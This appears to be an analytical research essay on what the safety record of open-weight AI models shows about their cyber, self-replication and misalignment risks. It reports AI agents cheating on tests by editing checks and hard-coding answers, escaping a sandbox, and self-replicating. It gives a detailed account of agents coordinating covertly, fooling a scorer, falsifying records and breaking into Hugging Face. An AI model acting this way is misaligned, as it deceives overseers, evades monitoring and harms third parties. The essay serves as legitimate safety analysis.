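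GLM-5.3's six Firefox versions are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's eight fixes out of 18, because each new version of Firefox contains many fixes and an attacker needs only enough of them to build one exploit. GLM-5.3 could therefore have failed on most individual fixes and still compromised every version. Reading files can also require less control of a computer than running arbitrary code.

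### Finding new flaws

Anthropic had a human expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and built a web page that combined them and could read a visitor's files. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer. This was a single trial with expert help, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed or what a novice could do with it.

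The trial does have one advantage over a benchmark, because GLM-5.3 could not have memorised flaws that nobody knew about. Memory was a problem in tests by Irregular, the security company that also ran GLM-5.3 through multistage attacks. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 had recalled the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. This sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found.

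Irregular has seen closed models do the same thing, and cutting off the internet does not solve this problem. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Its scores for finding flaws in well-known software may therefore overstate how well it could find them in a company's private code.

### Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview

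CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, before Anthropic's. According to Blanco, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. CAISI's earlier estimate for GLM-5.2 combined several cyber benchmarks. Because a lag in months summarises a model's hacking skills overall, it can't show whether the model equals another at a particular task.

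| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Internal OSS-Fuzz benchmark, full control (Anthropic) | 4% | 6% |
| ExploitBench, partial credit | 54.4% (Z.ai, three rounds pooled) | 57.2% (CAISI) |
| Multistage attacks on CyScenarioBench | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once (Irregular) | 29.2% of runs (Anthropic) |

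GLM-5.3 is slightly behind in the first three rows, and the two results in the fourth use different measures. It also trails by five points on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI. None of these gaps is large. The closest matches are on exploit building, where Mythos Preview made its largest advance. There is much less evidence that GLM-5.3 can keep up through a long attack on a network.

Part of the confusion arises because testers used more than one version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, and that the version Glasswing's members received in April was much stronger. GLM-5.3 roughly matches GPT-5.5 on the Cyber ECI, so claims that GLM-5.3 equals "Mythos" are easier to defend for the early version.

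Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an obvious interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. In Anthropic's assessment, Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. They also reported that simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on. Lawfare cites an unnamed source who says that some American laboratories or their allies press the government every few months to ban open-weight models.

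The other two assessments make Anthropic's main finding more believable. Epoch AI, which sells no competing model, found that GLM-5.3 could build serious exploits by itself. CAISI might be tempted to play GLM-5.3 down, since it belongs to a government that likes to advertise America's lead over China, but it still rated the model above every other open-weight model. GLM-5.3 probably overlaps heavily with Mythos Preview at building exploits, but does not match it in every capability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

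### The lag for exploit building

On that reading, the lag can be calculated from the two models' release dates. It depends on which event counts as the start:

| Starting point | Date | Time until 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos model finishes training (Cloutier and colleagues' assumption) | Mid-February 2026 | 6.4 months |
| Selected organisations get Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 4.7 months |
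| The public gets Claude Fable 5, with safeguards | 9 June 2026 | 2.6 months |

The middle figure is the most useful because it measures how long defenders had the capability before everyone else. It becomes 4.2 months, close to CAISI's estimate, if the period ends with Z.ai's announcement on 14 August.

CAISI had also estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber, so the lag stayed about the same even though closed models had improved unusually fast in April.

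In these figures, heavy overlap counts as catching up. If catching up requires full equality with Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 never caught up, and the lag had grown to eight months by early December.

### Attacks since the release

According to Blanco, Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that people associated with Mythos, but he saw little public evidence that anything had changed. He argued that if Anthropic had released Mythos by accident, the world would probably have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden jump. He admitted that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

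By the end of October, Lambert was less sure. A series of critical vulnerabilities had emerged that month, including one in GitLab's software and a pair in the programming language PHP, known as PHP2Shell. Hackers then stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise. But he also thought the heavy workload of emergency security teams looked like "the system working", and that cryptocurrency was a poor guide to new harms because it had a long history of thefts.

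The public evidence does not connect these events to open-weight models. Researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). The Binance thieves hijacked one of the exchange's own AI tools, which the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post was the only new element in the attack. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen breaches, outages and new flaws from the autumn and does not attribute any of them to an open-weight model.

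Lambert noted that public reports attribute most of the AI-assisted attacks they document to closed models. This is partly because attacks that use closed models are easier to trace. The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two Anthropic reports on criminals and spies who used AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack. Anthropic can investigate such cases because the attackers use its service. If someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private computer, no AI company has logs of it, and the victim may never learn which model wrote the exploit.

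The lack of reports is still some evidence against conspicuous harm, because victims and journalists would notice a wave of successful attacks on browsers or hospitals even if they couldn't identify the model used. A moderate increase in ordinary data theft would be much harder to spot, especially while closed models are also improving and researchers are disclosing flaws at a record pace.

### Open-weight models in defence

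In the clearest defensive use so far, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Closed models have refused security requests from others besides Hugging Face. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that the developer who wrote it asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for help with security work, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker, and both refused.

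Open-weight models also make routine security checks cheaper. TraeAI reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities. A company that doesn't want to share its code can run the model on its own hardware. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't respond that fast, so developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly. A Lawfare column argues that keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should put their effort into securing computer systems.

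Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports part of Papadatos's case. Firefox's developers had already found and fixed the flaws that GLM-5.3 exploited, so a better scanner would not have protected anyone. Users were exposed because the fixes had not reached them. Programmes like Glasswing can temporarily worsen this problem, since every flaw they find leads to another fix that attackers can study. Faster updates would help with browsers, which can install them automatically, but Epoch AI points out that fixes are also slow to reach phones and router software.

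## Autonomy and misaligned behaviour

The misalignment form of the argument relies on people having run open-weight agents for years without disastrously losing control of them. That is reassuring only if those agents were capable of causing a disaster, which would require working through a long series of steps, recovering from mistakes and avoiding detection. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of part of this ability.

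### How METR measures time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the average time of their successful attempts. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success:

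p = σ(b × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, b is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function that CAISI uses in its ability scores. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

DeepSeek-R1-0528 has a 50% horizon of 31 minutes and an 80% horizon of just under four minutes. The curve through those two points gives it a 29% chance of completing a two-hour task. OpenAI's o3, a closed model that came out six weeks earlier, has a 44% chance.

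METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, so they are tidier than most real work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon can do roughly what a new freelancer could do in two hours, which is much less than someone who already knows the project could do in that time.

### The lag in time horizons

In June 2025, METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How far behind are open models*, METR added Kimi K2 Thinking that November, with a time horizon of 58 minutes. Each lag below is the time from the release of the first closed model with a longer horizon to the release of the open-weight model.

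| Open-weight model | Released | 50% time horizon (uncertainty range) | First closed model with a longer horizon | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 minutes (1 to 5) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes (2 to 11) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes (9 to 35) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.5 months |
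| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes (14 to 51) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 minutes (11 to 42) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes (13 to 64) | o1, December 2024 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 minutes | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |

The uncertainty ranges are wide enough to change these lags by months. DeepSeek-V3's horizon is only 15 seconds longer than that of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. If DeepSeek-V3's horizon had been slightly shorter, its lag would have been six months.

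The short lags of early 2025 may also understate how far DeepSeek trailed in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. DeepSeek's models had crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range by January 2025, and the lag then grew.

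Errors in the human completion times affect the lag less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But it would move open-weight and closed models in the same direction, so their order would stay much the same.

METR spent only about one working day eliciting the abilities of each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. With more work, it might have found longer time horizons and a shorter lag.

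Someone could also run a cheaper model more than once. The LessWrong user louismegatron argues in *louismegatron's Shortform* that Chinese open-weight models given two attempts perform about as well as the best American ones and still cost less. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one success in n attempts. With two attempts, DeepSeek-R1-0528's chance of success on a two-hour task would rise from 29% to 50%, more than o3's chance in one attempt.

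The independence assumption is doubtful, though. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks of about two hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt helps only with the mixed group. Repeated attempts are useful to someone who can check the results and discard the failures, but an agent trying to escape its operator's control might be caught after the first failure.

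METR's updates through May 2026 include no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking. Meanwhile, closed models improved so much that the tests could barely measure them. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR says any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with that set of tasks.

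### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself onto other computers would be hard to shut down. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers had agents break into a computer, transfer a model's weights and the software to run it, and start a working copy. Closed models can't access their own weights, so agents running on them copied an open-weight Qwen model instead.

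| Model | Weights | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | May 2025 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | February 2026 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | By May 2026 | 33% |

The percentages exclude refusals. By May 2026, an open-weight model small enough to run in compressed form on a good laptop could replicate itself as often as GPT-5.4 could replicate Qwen, but much less often than Opus 4.6 could. All the models broke into the target at high rates, so they differed mainly in whether they could get the copy running.

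These were prompted tests of ability, and making one copy is much easier than surviving on the internet. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measured whether copies could persist and replicate again on different systems. It tested open-weight and closed models and found significant obstacles, including losing track of earlier context and making poor decisions when several agents worked together.

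Hardware is another obstacle. METR ran its tests through hosting companies, and a rogue copy of a large model would need equipment comparable to theirs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that current large models are so expensive to store and run that their covert spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. The argument is good for a model as large as Kimi K3 but much weaker for one with 27 billion parameters.

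### AI research

An agent that can do AI research could improve itself or its successors. The published results for open-weight models are old. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary of METR's reports, DeepSeek-V3 was level with Claude 3 Opus on AI research tasks, and R1 was level with GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus is almost ten months older than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o is eight months older than R1, which implies a longer lag than the two DeepSeek models had in time horizons.

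METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research, including tasks that called for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If frontier models still lack this kind of judgement, the open-weight models behind them probably do too, and the safety record of those open-weight models can't show how a capable autonomous researcher would behave.

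### Cheating and misalignment

Researchers have studied the tendencies of open-weight models less than their abilities. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* is one of the few broad assessments. It reports concerning levels of sabotage ability and a concerning tendency to self-replicate, but no sign of long-term malicious goals. The tendency to self-replicate bears more directly on misalignment than the sabotage ability does.

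METR also looked for cheating when it measured the horizons of the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Each model made 1,048 attempts at METR's longer tasks. An automated monitor flagged suspicious runs, and METR's staff read the worst of them. They found 15 attempts to cheat by R1-0528, 10 by DeepSeek-V3 and between two and six by each of the other four models. The models usually hard-coded the answers that the tests expected, or edited the tests although METR had told them not to. None of the attempts to cheat earned a full score.

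Closed models also cheat. UK AISI checked its cyber tests for runs in which a model went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule without being prompted to cheat. All five frontier models it examined had done so, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked the models about this behaviour afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

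METR's counts are not fairly comparable with UK AISI's because the tasks and definitions of cheating differed. Cheating rates also vary widely among closed models. In the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Given that range, whether a model's weights are public is unlikely to predict much about its tendency to cheat.

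### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known case of misbehaviour by AI agents, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, involved closed models. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how it developed.

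On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased, highly persistent model. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal server. OpenAI had also mistakenly given some agents impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, those agents noticed traces of the others on the server, and one set up a message board there.

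About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generated the secret text that proves success, so they could produce it for any task. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer, many on assignments from a single coordinating agent. Some ran experiments to help the group, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks.

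On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. The next day they uploaded malicious datasets, gained the ability to run code on Hugging Face's servers and started moving through its network. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 active on the board during this period, more than 90% quickly joined in, although their written reasoning showed they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. At least one agent declined because it considered the uploads malicious.

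The agents also learned to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents disguised commands as other commands, always on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they aimed to deceive the scorer, not people.

One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was "a major warning shot". A reader replied that there may be a simple explanation, which is that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator. The investigators' evidence fits that explanation, since the agents were trying to get passing scores and showed no sign of a long-term plan. The attack still counts as misalignment in the relevant sense, because neither OpenAI nor anyone else wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

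### Whether open-weight models could do the same

The attack required several abilities, some of which open-weight models have. GLM-5.3 can build exploits, and Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack in one of ten runs. The later steps of the simulated attack need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

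There is less evidence about coordination. According to Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K2.5*, the model can direct up to 100 copies of itself through as many as 1,500 tool calls. One agent creates and manages the others, and the software gives them a way to communicate. OpenAI's agents had no built-in channel, but they found one, agreed on rules for sharing it and recruited agents that were working on other tasks. No published test shows an open-weight model doing this unprompted.

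It is also uncertain whether open-weight models would be as persistent. Many of OpenAI's agents spent days looking for a way to pass, and there is no METR time horizon for the strongest open-weight models of 2026. If open-weight models still trail by about seven months on long tasks, they will match the public closed models of July 2026 in about February 2027. They may take longer to match the unreleased model.

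Open-weight models have also had fewer opportunities for this kind of behaviour. The attack began with tens of thousands of agents sharing one server, and few people who download a model can afford to run it on that scale. Hosting companies and large businesses can, so the same conditions could arise outside the frontier laboratories. But in ordinary use of open-weight models, hundreds of capable agents have rarely discovered one another.

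### What access to the weights adds

Open weights let different researchers test exactly the same model. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out that a developer can't change the weights later, whereas outsiders have no such guarantee with a closed service. Researchers can also fine-tune the model to see whether it was hiding an ability, or look for internal signals that it recognises a test, suppress them, and check whether its behaviour changes.

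Access to the weights also lets testers examine the model without its host's filters. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with a filter and reasoning switched on, and on another company's servers with neither. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the filter or from reasoning. Testers who run the weights themselves can change one setting at a time to see which is responsible.

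The investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* still called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets.

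But the weights contain no record of what a model has done. OpenAI had transcripts of the attack because the agents ran on its own systems, while the owner of a private server might never read the logs. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence for open-weight agents than for agents on a closely monitored service.

### Inability and good alignment

A model can behave well because it has no tendency to misbehave, or because it can't find or carry out the harmful action. These two cases may look the same from the outside. For example, an agent that never notices a hidden message board can't join an attack planned on it, even if it would otherwise have joined.

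A clean record is weaker evidence that an agent won't misbehave if it had few real opportunities to do so, and weaker models can recognise and use fewer opportunities. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without misbehaving. If it had a real opportunity in every run, one can be 95% confident that it takes such opportunities less than 0.3% of the time. If it had a real opportunity in only 20 runs, the rate could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

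METR's transcripts show that DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to cheat 15 times, or in 1.4% of runs, but never got a full score by cheating. Someone who looked only for successful cheating might therefore have called the model honest. The attempts were rare, but they are still informative about its tendencies.

Test results are also easier to trust for less capable models, because a model that can't tell a test from real use is less likely to behave well only during tests. Researchers can't safely assume the same of a stronger successor, even one from the same developer. METR warns that its own tests would not reliably catch a model that deliberately performed badly.

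To tell whether a model is unable to misbehave or just not inclined to, a tester can give it an easy opportunity, such as a working password in a file it has to read. The tester first confirms that the model can use the password when told to. If the model then doesn't use it in hundreds of ordinary runs, inability is unlikely to be the reason.

Some open-weight models have already failed less formal tests of this kind. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, reports that Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment and onto the internet through a configuration flaw. The entry reports no direct harm. Neither incident required the skill or coordination of the Hugging Face attack.

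## Which capability range the safety record covers

The argument from the safety record has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have used open-weight models widely for years.
2. No catastrophe has followed.
3. The models were capable enough that a catastrophe would have been likely if the danger were real.
4. The danger is therefore small.

The value of a clean safety record as evidence depends mostly on how capable the models were. Nobody treats fifty years of pocket calculator use without a catastrophe as evidence about AI. A clean record is stronger evidence if the models were more capable and the public has had them for longer.

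### Wide use and the harm so far

Open-weight models are widely used. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, 140,000 of Llama and 38,000 of models from the French company Mistral. These counts come from AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay that opposes restrictions on open models.

It is harder to establish how much people use the newest models. Lambert (2026) says in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a few successful models get nearly all the adoption, and that many users who set up an open model never replace it. A release date therefore marks when people could start using a model, and most actual use may involve older ones.

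The safety record contains no catastrophe, but it does include serious harm from fake sexual images made with open image generators. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that many of these generators run on a phone or laptop, and someone who wants such an image needs little other skill. Here open models clearly had the necessary ability, and harm followed within about two years.

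Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of the argument from the safety record in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, which they wrote in March 2023, days after someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model. They noted that slightly weaker models had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They argued that people should rethink the risk if a few more months passed without such reports.

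Their argument was about disinformation and spam, and the claim about capability was reasonable for those harms because they require fluent text, which LLaMA could already write. A few quiet months were therefore informative about those harms, but not about hacking, because even Llama 3.1, released more than a year later, failed every time it tried to run an exploit in Meta's tests.

### How long each level has been public

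The table below counts exposure up to 5 December 2026. It includes the capability levels at which Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The numbers in brackets are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), mostly from Epoch AI's May 2026 data.

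| Capability level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Exposure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (113) | GPT-4, March 2023, or earlier | Llama 2, July 2023 | 41 months | General capability only |
| GPT-4 (126) | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 28 months | General capability only |
| Anthropic's added biology safeguards (143) | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 16 months | General capability only |
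| OpenAI's added biology safeguards (147 to 150) | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026, or Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 7 to 10 months | General capability only |
| Mythos Preview in exploit building | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, about 28 August 2026 | 3 months | Hacking tests |
| Current frontier (174) | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | None | None | General capability only |

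The two biology rows are the least certain. ChatGPT Agent has no ECI score, so the table places it between o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold, and GPT-5, which came out a month after ChatGPT Agent. The ECI also doesn't measure biology. Two months before Claude Opus 4 came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a higher ECI score than Opus 4 would get, so general capability alone doesn't explain when each company added safeguards.

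Dates based on a biology test could be months earlier or later than these. A version of gpt-oss that OpenAI fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests in August 2025, more than five months before Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on the ECI. Qwen3, on the other hand, may have been weaker in virology than its general score suggests, but Alibaba published no biology test results for it.

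Small differences in score also affect the length of exposure. DeepSeek-R1-0528 came out six days after Claude Opus 4 and scored about one point lower. If it counts as a match, exposure at that level rises from 16 months to 18.

The Mythos Preview row has better evidence because testers gave both models the same exploit-building tasks, but it still counts heavy overlap as a match. GLM-5.3 remains well behind newer closed models. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test on ExploitGym, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

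Among open-weight models that have been public for at least a year, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores highest, at about 146. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 27 points higher. That gap is larger than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although Epoch AI's recalculations make comparisons between old and new scores approximate.

### The chance of a clean record if the danger is real

A simple model shows how much these periods of exposure can prove. Suppose that severe harm never happens while public models are below some threshold, and that above it, severe harm happens at an average rate of λ times a year. If events are independent, the chance of seeing none in T years above the threshold is

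P(no severe harm) = exp(−λT)

At a rate of 0.2 catastrophes a year, or one every five years, there could easily have been none so far. If Llama 2 was already above the threshold, T is 3.4 years and the chance of a clean record is 51%. If the threshold is at Mythos Preview's level, T is 0.3 years and the chance is 94%.

The next table varies both the threshold and the rate. It uses 0.75 years for the OpenAI level, about the middle of the estimated range. The last column gives the highest yearly rate that is still plausible after a clean record, which is the rate at which the chance of seeing no harm falls to 5%.

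| Where the danger starts | T (years) | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | Highest plausible λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.4 | 84% | 51% | 3% | Under 0.1% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2.4 | 89% | 62% | 9% | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's biology safeguards | 1.4 | 93% | 76% | 25% | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's biology safeguards | 0.75 | 96% | 86% | 47% | 11% | 4 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.3 | 99% | 94% | 74% | 41% | 10 |

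The safety record is strong evidence against the belief that models like Llama 2 would cause a catastrophe every year, because the actual outcome would have had only a 3% chance if that were true. It is much weaker evidence against the expectation of one catastrophe every five years, and almost no evidence against the view that the danger began with GLM-5.3.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that models above the threshold cause a catastrophe every five years on average, and a 50% chance that they cause none. By Bayes' rule, the clean record should lower the first probability to 34% if the threshold is at Llama 2's level, but only to 48.5% if it is at Mythos Preview's level.

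A low rate of attacks can still mean high expected harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, for example through a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million. At that rate, there would be a 97% chance of no attack so far even if such models had been public since Llama 2. The essay doesn't treat this as decisive against open release, because open-weight models may reduce the larger risk of an AI takeover by helping safety research and making society more aware of AI.

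### Delay and undetected harm

The basic formula assumes that an attack can happen on the day the weights come out and that everyone learns which kind of model helped. Both assumptions make the record look stronger than it is. If preparation takes d years and people trace only a share q of the attacks to an open-weight model, the formula becomes

P(no known harm) = exp(−qλ(T − d))

when T is longer than d, and 1 when it isn't. The following table uses one severe event a year, a rate at which the basic formula gives the record some force. It assumes six months of preparation and that people trace half the attacks.

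| Where the danger starts | No adjustment | Six-month delay | Half of attacks traced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3% | 6% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| Anthropic's biology safeguards | 25% | 41% | 50% | 64% |
| OpenAI's biology safeguards | 47% | 78% | 69% | 88% |
| Mythos Preview | 74% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

Assuming a six-month delay, the record provides no evidence about attacks that need a model like GLM-5.3. The actual delay may be shorter for a simple hack and longer for a biological weapon.

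Even an obvious harm can be hard to trace to AI. If someone deliberately started an epidemic that killed thousands, investigators might never learn whether the attacker had used a model.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought malicious uses of language models would not have stayed hidden, because in 2023 people had quickly noticed many harmless or lazy misuses. These included students' essays, a flood of machine-written submissions to a science fiction magazine, and error-filled investment advice from the news site CNET. The argument is persuasive for spam and disinformation, which have to reach the public to work, but less so for theft from a private network.

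The rate may also change after a release. People need time to build harnesses and fine-tune the model, so the first months may be the safest. Or the danger may peak early and then fall as defenders fix the most exposed systems, in which case a quiet first year is better evidence than the formula implies.

### If the danger grows gradually

Assuming a sharp threshold strengthens the case for worry, because it makes everything that happened below the threshold irrelevant. Sceptics can reasonably reject that assumption. Scott Alexander expects small attacks before large ones, and he adds in Astral Codex Ten that AI would probably make bioterrorism attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. Even if it didn't, he thinks hacking alone would get people's attention.

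If harm grows gradually, the record of weaker models does say something about stronger ones. Suppose the yearly rate of severe harm from open-weight models has grown by a factor of g every year since Llama 2. The total exposure is then equivalent to

(1 − g^(−T)) / ln g

years at today's rate. If the rate has doubled every year, the 3.4 years since Llama 2 are worth about 16 months at today's rate. If it has grown tenfold every year, they are worth about five months. With a current rate of one catastrophe a year, the chance of a clean record would be 27% in the first case and 65% in the second.

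The strength of the safety record depends heavily on how steeply danger rises with capability, and the evidence on this differs by field. Open-weight models improved steeply at building exploits within one summer. Their scores on written virology tests rose more gradually, but what novices can do in a laboratory could still rise suddenly without a matching jump in scores.

The shape of the curve also matters for policy. The industry letter that Nvidia signed proposes protections tied to demonstrated harms. That approach works fairly well if small harms come first and governments respond to them, but if harm rises sharply past some capability threshold, the first demonstrated harm could be a catastrophe.

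Alexander does not extend his reassurance to an AI takeover. He argues that a capable AI planning one would try not to alert anybody until it was ready, so there might be no small attempts to learn from. The record of less capable models is even weaker evidence when the argument is about misalignment, since those models may have behaved well only because they could not do otherwise.

### Earlier warnings that failed

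Sceptics can point out that similar warnings have been wrong before. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019. Many said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Five years later, according to Willison, anyone could train a similar model from scratch for about $20, and much larger ones were freely available.

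Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, has since reconsidered the decision. In an essay that Willison quotes, he argues that well-founded forecasts of harm tend to come true eventually, but that people are bad at predicting when and on what scale.

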